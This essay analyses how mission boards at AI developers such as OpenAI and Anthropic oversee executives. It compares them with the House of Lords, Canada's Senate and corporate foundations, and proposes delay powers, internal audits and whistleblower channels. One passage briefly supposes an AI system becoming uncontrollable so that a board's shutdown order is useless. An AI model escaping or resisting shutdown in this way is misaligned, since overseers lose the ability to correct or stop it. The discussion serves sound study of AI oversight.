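Until 1911 the Lords could reject any bill. They rejected the budget in 1909, and the Liberal government responded with the Parliament Act 1911, which ended most of their vetoes. The king had promised to appoint hundreds of new peers if necessary, so the Lords passed the Act rather than be outnumbered. An amending Act of 1949 shortened the delay they could impose. Their power now depends on the kind of bill:

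- They can delay a bill that deals only with taxes or spending by one month.
- They can delay most other bills that start in the Commons by about a year. The Commons must pass the bill in two successive sessions, with at least a year between its first main debate there and its final passage the second time. It can then become law without the Lords' consent.
- They keep an absolute veto over bills that start in the Lords and bills to extend a parliament beyond five years. They can also reject most secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under existing Acts.

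The Commons has used this override only seven times since 1911, most recently to pass the hunting ban in 2004. Ministers usually prefer to compromise because a year's delay takes up scarce parliamentary time, and an election might come before the bill passes.

A convention also restrains the Lords. Labour won a large majority in the 1945 election but had very few peers. The Conservative leader in the Lords, the future Lord Salisbury, agreed that they would not block bills the government had promised in its manifesto. Under this Salisbury convention, peers may still amend such a bill, as long as they don't wreck it. No court enforces the convention, and peers follow it mainly because they know they have no mandate from voters.

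Most of the Lords' influence comes from amendments. If the Lords amend a bill the Commons has passed, the bill returns to the Commons, which can accept the change, reject it or suggest an alternative. The bill then goes back and forth between the chambers, a process members call ping-pong. If each chamber insists on its position and neither offers anything new, the bill fails. To avoid this, peers who want to continue the argument usually reword their amendment.

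Most members of the House of Lords are life peers, and the prime minister decides how many peers to create, with no upper limit. An appointments commission checks candidates' suitability and recommends some who belong to no party. Twenty-six Church of England bishops also sit in the Lords. A law passed in 2026 removed the last hereditary peers. Members can retire, and they lose their seats if they miss an entire session or receive a long prison sentence. A government cannot dismiss peers who vote against it, but it can still appoint more who will vote for it, as the government threatened to do in 1911.

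### How many defeats survive

When the Lords defeats the government, the Commons can reverse the amendment, so the government does not have to change its policy. Meg Russell, a political scientist at University College London, and her colleague Maria Sciara studied these defeats in the years after 1999, when most hereditary peers left, and found that ministers eventually accepted about four in ten, including some on important policies.

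The Lords defeated the government a record 128 times in the 2021–22 session. At the earlier rate, about 50 of those defeats would have led to a lasting change, although Boris Johnson's government may have been less willing to compromise than Tony Blair's.

The figure may understate the chamber's influence. Peers often withdraw an amendment after a minister promises to deal with the problem, and a count of defeats doesn't include those promises. In later research with other colleagues, Russell examined more than 4,000 proposed amendments to 12 bills. Nearly all the successful ones came from the government, but most of the government's amendments that changed policy responded to pressure from members of either chamber.

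Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway. A minister may accept an amendment because officials had already noticed the mistake, and give peers the credit to keep their goodwill. The same uncertainty affects the delays at OpenAI, where executives might have withdrawn a model even without a committee. But for the Lords, researchers can at least read the original bill, the arguments against it and the final text.

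### The dispute over AI and copyright

The Data (Use and Access) Bill began in the Lords in October 2024. It covered digital identity checks, the sharing of customer data and changes to privacy law, but not how developers train AI models. In December the government opened a separate consultation, in which it favoured letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out.

Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, used the data bill to oppose this. Her amendments would have made developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Copyright owners already had rights over their work, but a novelist can hardly sue if she cannot find out whether a company copied her books. Ministers replied that they needed to finish the consultation and deal with the subject as a whole. They also worried that strict rules would drive AI companies abroad.

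| Lords vote in 2025 | For | Against | What the Commons did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 | Removed the amendments in committee |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 | Rejected the new version on 14 May |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 | Rejected it on 22 May |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 | Rejected it on 3 June |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 | Rejected it on 10 June |

On 14 May, MPs rejected Kidron's proposal by 297 votes to 168. Ministers argued that it would cost public money, an area in which the Lords traditionally defer to the Commons. Kidron rewrote the proposal and kept pressing it, but even after five defeats in the Lords, the government had not accepted a duty of disclosure. The Lords gave way on 11 June, and the bill became law on 19 June.

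The government made smaller concessions. Before the May votes, it had promised an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within 12 months of the bill becoming law. It later shortened this to nine months and promised Parliament a progress statement after six. Musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney had joined the campaign, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he regretted presenting the opt-out as the government's preferred option. Kidron's votes kept the subject in the news, but the artists' campaign might have drawn similar attention without them.

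Peers had more legal power in this dispute than usual. Because the bill had started in the Lords, the Commons could not use the Parliament Acts to pass it without them. If peers had kept insisting, the government would have lost the bill and had to start again with a new one. But blocking the bill would have left in place the law Kidron wanted to change, without forcing any developer to disclose anything. It would also have destroyed many unrelated measures that peers supported. Their threat was weak, so ministers had good reason to expect them to stop.

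Another campaign over the same bill went better. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, wanted to make it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. The government agreed with her aim and worked on the wording, and the final Act contains the offence. Kidron's aim, by contrast, would have committed ministers to a policy they had not chosen. Both women were amending the same bill, so a stronger veto cannot explain Owen's success.

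### Canada's Senate after 2016

Canada's senators have more formal power than British peers. They can reject almost any bill outright, although they cannot introduce bills that tax or spend. They can only delay most constitutional amendments, because the Commons can override them after 180 days. The prime minister in effect chooses the 105 senators, who may stay until they are 75.

For most of its history the Senate rarely used its power to reject a government's bills. An exception came in 1991, when a tied vote killed a bill on abortion. In 1990, Prime Minister Brian Mulroney had used a special constitutional power to appoint eight extra senators and get a new sales tax passed. As in Britain in 1911, a government that controls appointments can overcome a hostile chamber without changing the chamber's legal powers.

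Justin Trudeau tried to make senators more independent. He expelled Liberal senators from the party's parliamentary caucus in 2014, and as prime minister he set up an advisory board in 2016 to propose candidates on merit. Most of those he appointed joined no party. The prime minister still makes the final choice, so critics suspected that many of the new senators would share his views even without taking his orders. The same doubt arises about company directors who are formally independent.

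The new senators amended more bills. In the parliament of 2015 to 2019, the Senate amended at least one government bill in five, compared with hardly any in the previous parliament, but in the end it blocked none of them. The increase coincided with a change of government as well as the new appointments, and ministers who had promised an independent Senate may have been more willing to accept its amendments.

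The first big test was Bill C-14, on assisted dying. Canada's Supreme Court had struck down the criminal ban in 2015 and given Parliament until 6 June 2016 to write new rules. The government's bill allowed assistance only for people whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". The court had not mentioned this condition, and many senators thought it was unconstitutional.

The deadline passed while the Senate was debating. On 8 June senators voted by 41 to 30 to remove the condition, and a week later they sent the amended bill to the Commons. The Commons accepted several smaller changes but restored the condition. On 17 June senators accepted the bill by 44 votes to 28. They could legally have refused, but Canada had no national rules on assisted dying by then, and further debate would have prolonged the uncertainty for doctors and patients.

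The law later moved towards the senators' position, when a Quebec court ruled against the condition in 2019 and Parliament removed it in 2021. This shows that the senators had identified a real legal problem, though not that they were right about the policy, since some disability groups believed that the original limit had protected vulnerable people. The Commons had heard the senators' objection and gone ahead anyway, and only a court ruling made the government reconsider.

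Appointment probably made senators more willing to give way. In 2014 Canada's Supreme Court explained that the country's founders had preferred appointed senators to elected ones so that the Senate would not become a rival to the Commons. British reformers have often denied that elections would make the Lords such a rival. Russell (2012) quotes Paddy Ashdown, a former Liberal Democrat leader, who claimed that 61 of the world's 77 second chambers were elected and that none had weakened the lower chamber's primacy. A Labour politician then told the Commons that none of the 61 other countries had an appointed chamber. This was false, since Canada's senators are appointed.

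### Delaying a decision or dismissing its maker

Neither the Lords nor the Canadian Senate can dismiss a government, which stays in office as long as it has the support of the elected chamber. But either chamber can object to one clause of a bill and support everything else. In 2023 OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman but had no established procedure for delaying a single decision. Its directors could have ordered a delay under their general authority, but they would have had to invent the procedure during a dispute.

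A routine power to delay releases might have addressed some of the OpenAI directors' worries better. Mira Murati had told them that Altman misreported legal advice to skip a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Under a hypothetical rule, any two directors could have postponed the release for 30 days and required a written answer from the company's lawyers. If the review had been skipped, staff could have done it during the delay. If Murati was mistaken, OpenAI would have lost a month and kept its chief executive. The delay would not have restored the directors' trust in Altman.

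OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now block a release. The British and Canadian record suggests that its members may mostly use this power to delay releases. Peers could have blocked the data bill and senators could have blocked Bill C-14, but both groups sought changes instead and then gave way. A total veto is hard to use if its holder dislikes only part of a proposal or expects blame for everything lost with it. A power only to delay for a limited time commits its holders to less, so they may use it more readily, but executives can easily wait until the delay ends and go ahead.

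### Where companies differ from parliaments

Peers and senators give way mainly because voters chose the people they are opposing. Mueller, Vatter and Dick (2021) point out that formal powers and membership do not fully explain a second chamber's legitimacy. The Lords, for example, have an absolute veto over some bills but hardly dare to use it. The public did not elect AI executives such as Dario Amodei or Sam Altman, so the directors and trustees who supervise them have less reason to defer. If a mission board does give way, the decision goes to executives or investors, whom the public cannot remove as it can the politicians to whom a second chamber defers.

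Publicity makes a weak power stronger. Each time Kidron defeated the government, there was a recorded debate, a vote count and more news coverage, and ministers had to defend their position. Company directors usually object in private, so executives can refuse them without explaining why to anyone else. But publishing every objection could reveal unreleased products to rivals and a model's weaknesses to criminals, and executives might tell directors less. A company could instead publish a short account some months after each dispute, with dangerous details removed. Outsiders could then judge the directors' work, but the account would come too late to put pressure on management during the dispute.

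Review also takes time and staff. *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* (Brown and Garlick, 2023) studied American state legislatures, where some members have full-time jobs and substantial staff while others meet briefly with little help. In the better-resourced legislatures, the second chamber was less likely to accept the first chamber's bills unchanged. The Lords have clerks, a research library and specialist committees that do not answer to ministers. A part-time director of an AI developer, like a part-time legislator, has little time or help to review a long technical report on a model, and most of the people who could explain the report work for management.

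Competition makes delay more harmful to a company than to a legislature. If Parliament passes a law a year late and it stays in force for twenty years, the country loses about a twentieth of the benefit, and no rival legislature can take Parliament's place in the meantime. A developer whose model would lead the market for four months loses a quarter of that lead if directors delay the release by one month. By Tsebelis and Money's reasoning, this should give directors great bargaining power, because executives will concede a lot to avoid waiting. But executives also have a strong reason to remove the directors' power to delay, or to keep them from finding grounds to use it.

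Staff and investors can also leave a company much more easily than citizens can leave a country. MPs who lose a vote in the Lords have no other parliament to join, but OpenAI's employees threatened in 2023 to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Few people would resign over a month's delay, so directors who can postpone a decision run less risk of a revolt than directors who can only dismiss the chief executive. But if the company lost its lead because of repeated delays, researchers could still move to a faster rival, and investors could decline to fund the next model.

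## What the cases share and where they differ

Insulated bodies have often opposed executives, owners or elected politicians, but they have found it much harder to make their decisions last. The clearest exception is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which replaced most of a company's board in 2025 and has not had to reverse that decision. The table leaves out Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta because no trust or non-profit chooses their directors.

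| Body | Who appoints it | Mandate | Decisions that reach it | What it knows | Who can override it | How it used its power | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board, 2023 | The board itself | Mission before profit | Any, but with no set procedure for delaying a release | What executives told it | Staff and Microsoft, in practice | Dismissed Sam Altman | No, he returned within days |
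| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | The Foundation's board | Mission alone on safety | Choice of directors, safety measures, releases | Company papers; no known oversight staff | Attorneys general, through the courts | Requested two delays | Not public |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | A balance of humanity, investors and others | Choice of directors | What it requests from the company | Probably founders and employees together | Chose directors | Its first board majority lasted weeks |
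| Novo Nordisk Foundation | The foundation's board | A stable business, then research and charity | Choice of directors | Its chair once ran the company | Nobody, while it follows its charter | Replaced most directors | Yes, so far |
| Hershey's trustees, 2002 | The trustees | A school and its pupils | Sale of the company | Not in dispute | Attorney general and courts | Tried to sell | No, a court stopped them |
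| Massachusetts boards from 1990 | Shareholders, a third of the seats each year | Ordinary company duties | All board business | Mostly management's reports | Shareholders, by two-thirds, from 1992 | No single use, but companies invested more | Over the seven years studied |
| House of Lords | Mostly the prime minister | Revising bills | Nearly all bills | Public debate, a library, specialist committees | The Commons, on most bills | Five defeats over AI and copyright | It won a report, not a duty of disclosure |
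| Canadian Senate | The prime minister | Reviewing bills | Nearly all bills | Public debate | Nobody, on most bills | Amended the assisted dying bill | No, though Parliament later changed the law |

### The power to leave

OpenAI's investors could not remove its directors in 2023, but its staff won their dispute with the board because they could resign. This suggests that the right to appoint a board matters less than the power to leave or withhold money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), develops a general theory from the episode.

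The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies give up their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers shareholders a good price and plans to raise profits by doing something harmful. Each shareholder knows that their small holding will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the harm sell. Directors who want to keep control adopt the harmful policy before a bidder can.

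According to the note, OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders but gave shareholders' incentives to people with more power. Start-ups have little cash, so they pay staff and some suppliers partly in shares. An employee on a fixed salary, or a supplier waiting for payment, usually prefers a stable company to a risky one, but shares give them a large gain if the risk succeeds. Staff and suppliers who hold shares, whom the note calls "superstakeholders", can also stop the company from functioning, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do.

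The corporate governance scholar Roberto Tallarita made a related argument weeks after Altman's dismissal. According to Matteo Gatti's review for Jotwell, Tallarita argued that by hiring Altman and his colleagues, Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Tallarita doubts that a stricter contract would help, because investors would prefer companies that left more room for profit.

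Novo Nordisk fits the claim least well. Its foundation used appointment rights alone, and unhappy shareholders could only abstain or sell. Appointment rights are worth more at a company that doesn't depend on new investment or a small group of scarce researchers.

The note's suggestion that drift may be inevitable looks too strong. OpenAI was planning to end its non-profit's control when the note appeared, but later agreed to keep that control. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026, even though their employees held valuable shares. Nobody outside the companies knows whether those employees objected.

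### What a mandate needs

OpenAI's old board had a stricter mandate than any other company board in the table, and it could not trust what the chief executive told it. The mandate still led the directors to act, but they lacked verified evidence that would have persuaded anyone else.

OpenAI has since strengthened the mandate further. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that the company's charter protects directors from liability when they put the mission first on safety matters. The attorneys general also count every decision of the Safety and Security Committee as a safety matter. The committee is therefore legally well protected when it acts cautiously, but its members still have to find out when caution is needed. Company law gives them little guidance on that. In lecture slides, Gadinis (2026) describes directors' duty of oversight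 as one that "requires attention without specifying conclusions".

Managers can also filter what a board hears. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which a working group decides which risks to raise with the board. The developer scored 10% for reporting to the board and senior management, and zero for internal audit, which the policy did not mention.

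The House of Lords complicates the claim that a mandate has little effect without information and staff. Peers had clerks, researchers and months of public debate, yet they could not get a duty of disclosure into the data bill. Information helps a body find a good objection, but others may still reject it.

### Blocking a decision or dismissing its maker

A power over single decisions seems easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. The Lords often defeat the government, and OpenAI's committee requested two delays without a public crisis. The only such dismissal by a mission board at an AI developer nearly destroyed the company.

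But a single decision can do as much damage as a dismissal, as it did at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that independent directors would control the subsidiary's board and choose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the social mission and the brand, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. For about twenty years, the directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private.

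In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and years of litigation followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost more in market value during the dispute than Ben & Jerry's was worth, though other events may have caused part of the fall. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in their paper.

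Novo Nordisk is again the main exception. Its foundation had most of the votes and a former chief executive ready to become chair, so it could replace the board more easily than it could correct particular policies.

### Who enforces the mandate

Nobody outside xAI stopped it from dropping its benefit-corporation status, while two state attorneys general pressed OpenAI to keep its non-profit in control. Their involvement is the most obvious reason OpenAI's mission kept more legal protection than xAI's. Fried and Reiter trace that protection to OpenAI's origin as a non-profit, which gave the two states authority over it. No regulator has that kind of authority over a company that starts as an ordinary business.

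Outside enforcers also have limits. In *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, Tallarita (2024) uses Elon Musk's lawsuit to show how hard it is to make a social purpose binding. Fried and Reiter cite Tallarita's view that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police non-profits adequately, and add that attorneys general may lack the political influence to take on OpenAI.

Hershey is the hardest case to fit with the others because it shows that an enforcer can preserve a structure while changing whom it serves. Pennsylvania's attorney general kept the trust in control of the company for the sake of a town, but the trust existed to support a school.

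### Too weak, too strong, or too few

Most critics expect mission boards to do too little, but Fried and Reiter worry that they will also do too much. The directors they call "guardians" answer to nobody with money at stake, and nobody can reward them for advancing a mission as open-ended as the benefit of humanity. Such directors may harm both investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They count Ben & Jerry's as an example. They also count OpenAI in 2023, because Altman stayed while several researchers known for their concern about safety eventually left.

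Two cases are a small sample, and the OpenAI example works only if the directors dismissed Altman for the sake of safety. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other reasons. Fried and Reiter also expect Anthropic to run less risk, because a large majority of its investors could abolish the trust. They wrote this in May 2026, before Anthropic's stock-market listing apparently moved that power from investors to founders and employees.

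Fried and Reiter's paper is more persuasive on Hershey and Novo Nordisk. Hershey's trust and Novo Nordisk's foundation need the companies' profits to pay for a school, research and grants, so their interests are close to those of other shareholders. OpenAI's mission may require it to give up a profitable product, so Fried and Reiter expect much sharper conflicts there.

Tallarita's deeper objection is that a board's right to decide is useful only if its decisions can still take effect. No contract can foresee everything, so companies give someone, usually the board, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. But if an AI system became uncontrollable, the board's order to switch it off would be useless. Board Agenda quotes his conclusion that governance innovations "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He wants legal controls as strict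 as those on nuclear proliferation. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that society has long experience of companies developing technologies that can do both great good and massive harm, and should use it to shape public rules as well as companies' own governance.

Defenders can accept much of this, and Tallarita agrees that good governance can help in the meantime. He recommends directors who have more varied viewpoints and give the work more time than usual. Most of the decisions that might lead to an uncontrollable system also come while people can still stop a training run, as OpenAI's staff did in September 2026. Hart and Zingales themselves list entrenched boards, like those of charitable foundations, among the remedies for drift.

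Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's settlement protects the mission better than the earlier plans did, but that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Neither side has a good answer to competition. Fried and Reiter doubt that one or two careful boards would do society much good while other developers lack them.

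### Proposals for redesign

Separating the membership of the OpenAI Foundation's board from that of the company's board would stop most of the Foundation's directors from having to judge themselves. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that some distance between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep profit from overriding other goals. But the Foundation's directors would know less about the company, and Fried and Reiter suspect that company directors without a Foundation seat would care less about the mission. A sensible compromise would be to keep most Foundation directors off the company's board but let them attend its meetings and read its papers, as Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, already does.

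Outsiders cannot be sure which directors Anthropic's trust has chosen. Fried and Reiter name Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, as one of the four in April 2026, instead of Chris Liddell. They also found that, before the listing, some board decisions could require either the consent of the investors' director or the votes of 61% of the directors. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board, and the agreement that listed the affected decisions was unpublished. Anthropic should publish the trust agreement and related contracts, which would show what the trust controls and who can override it. This would cost little, though an opponent could use the exact thresholds to plan a campaign against the trust.

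A board should have its own staff to check what management tells it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied on Mira Murati's account of whether GPT-4 Turbo had skipped a safety review. An internal audit team could have checked that account. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes such a team as independent of senior management and answerable to the board. The team tests whether the company's controls work, so directors don't have to rely on management's assurances.

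Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three kinds of audit:

- Audits of a model's dangerous abilities give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce specialists, can hold up a release, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards.
- Audits of surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, cost less and stay valid for longer.
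- Audits of governance check who approves releases and whether problems reach the right people. They are the cheapest, and would have been enough to settle the GPT-4 Turbo question.

Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major releases at about 110 days, so roughly three releases could pass between annual audits. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety teams' time. Giving auditors access to code and test results also increases the risk of leaks. An internal chief auditor could limit that risk by giving outside specialists only the information each task requires. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are already expected to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board.

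Boards should protect employees who report problems. Ilya Sutskever feared leaks when he reported his concerns about Altman in 2023. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive such reports. Listed companies already need a similar channel for complaints about accounting. The channel would take staff time and could bring unfair accusations, so someone would have to investigate before the board acted. It would also do little if employees stayed silent to protect the value of their shares.

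Directors should be able to delay a decision for a fixed time. A power to postpone a release for 30 days would have given the 2023 board an alternative to dismissal. At the release rate that Gomez and colleagues report, each delay would use up more than a quarter of the time between major models. A yearly cap on the number of delays would limit the total time lost. The power would work best if the board had staff who could use the time to investigate.

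None of the measures above would stop a mass resignation. Another approach is to change what employees gain from speed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. It also discusses bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, which would raise money to pay staff in cash instead of shares. Both ideas have serious drawbacks. Safety is hard to measure, and share awards typically pay out after three years, perhaps long before a danger appears. Few investors would buy a bond that pays them less when the company meets its social goals.

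*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that state law require every AI start-up to have an outside auditor and a board safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. Requiring experts would address the lack of specialists on Anthropic's committee. The paper admits that the proposal would cost start-ups money they need for their models. Experts with no ties to the company or its rivals would also be hard to find, and a company that disliked the rule could incorporate in another state. Whitehead notes that states already compete for large companies by offering directors more legal protection.

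The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for a board committee and an external auditor. Its main advantage is that Meta and xAI signed it as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. It could help with the shortage of independent evidence about what developers do, though companies would have to pay the auditors and give more people access to their secrets. But the accord is voluntary. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg can replace directors who pursue the committee's work more seriously than they want, and an auditor whom the company selects and pays has a reason to avoid offending it. If the auditor could publish its main findings and the company had to explain publicly why it had dismissed an auditor, it would be harder for a company to abandon the arrangement quietly, as xAI did with its public mission.
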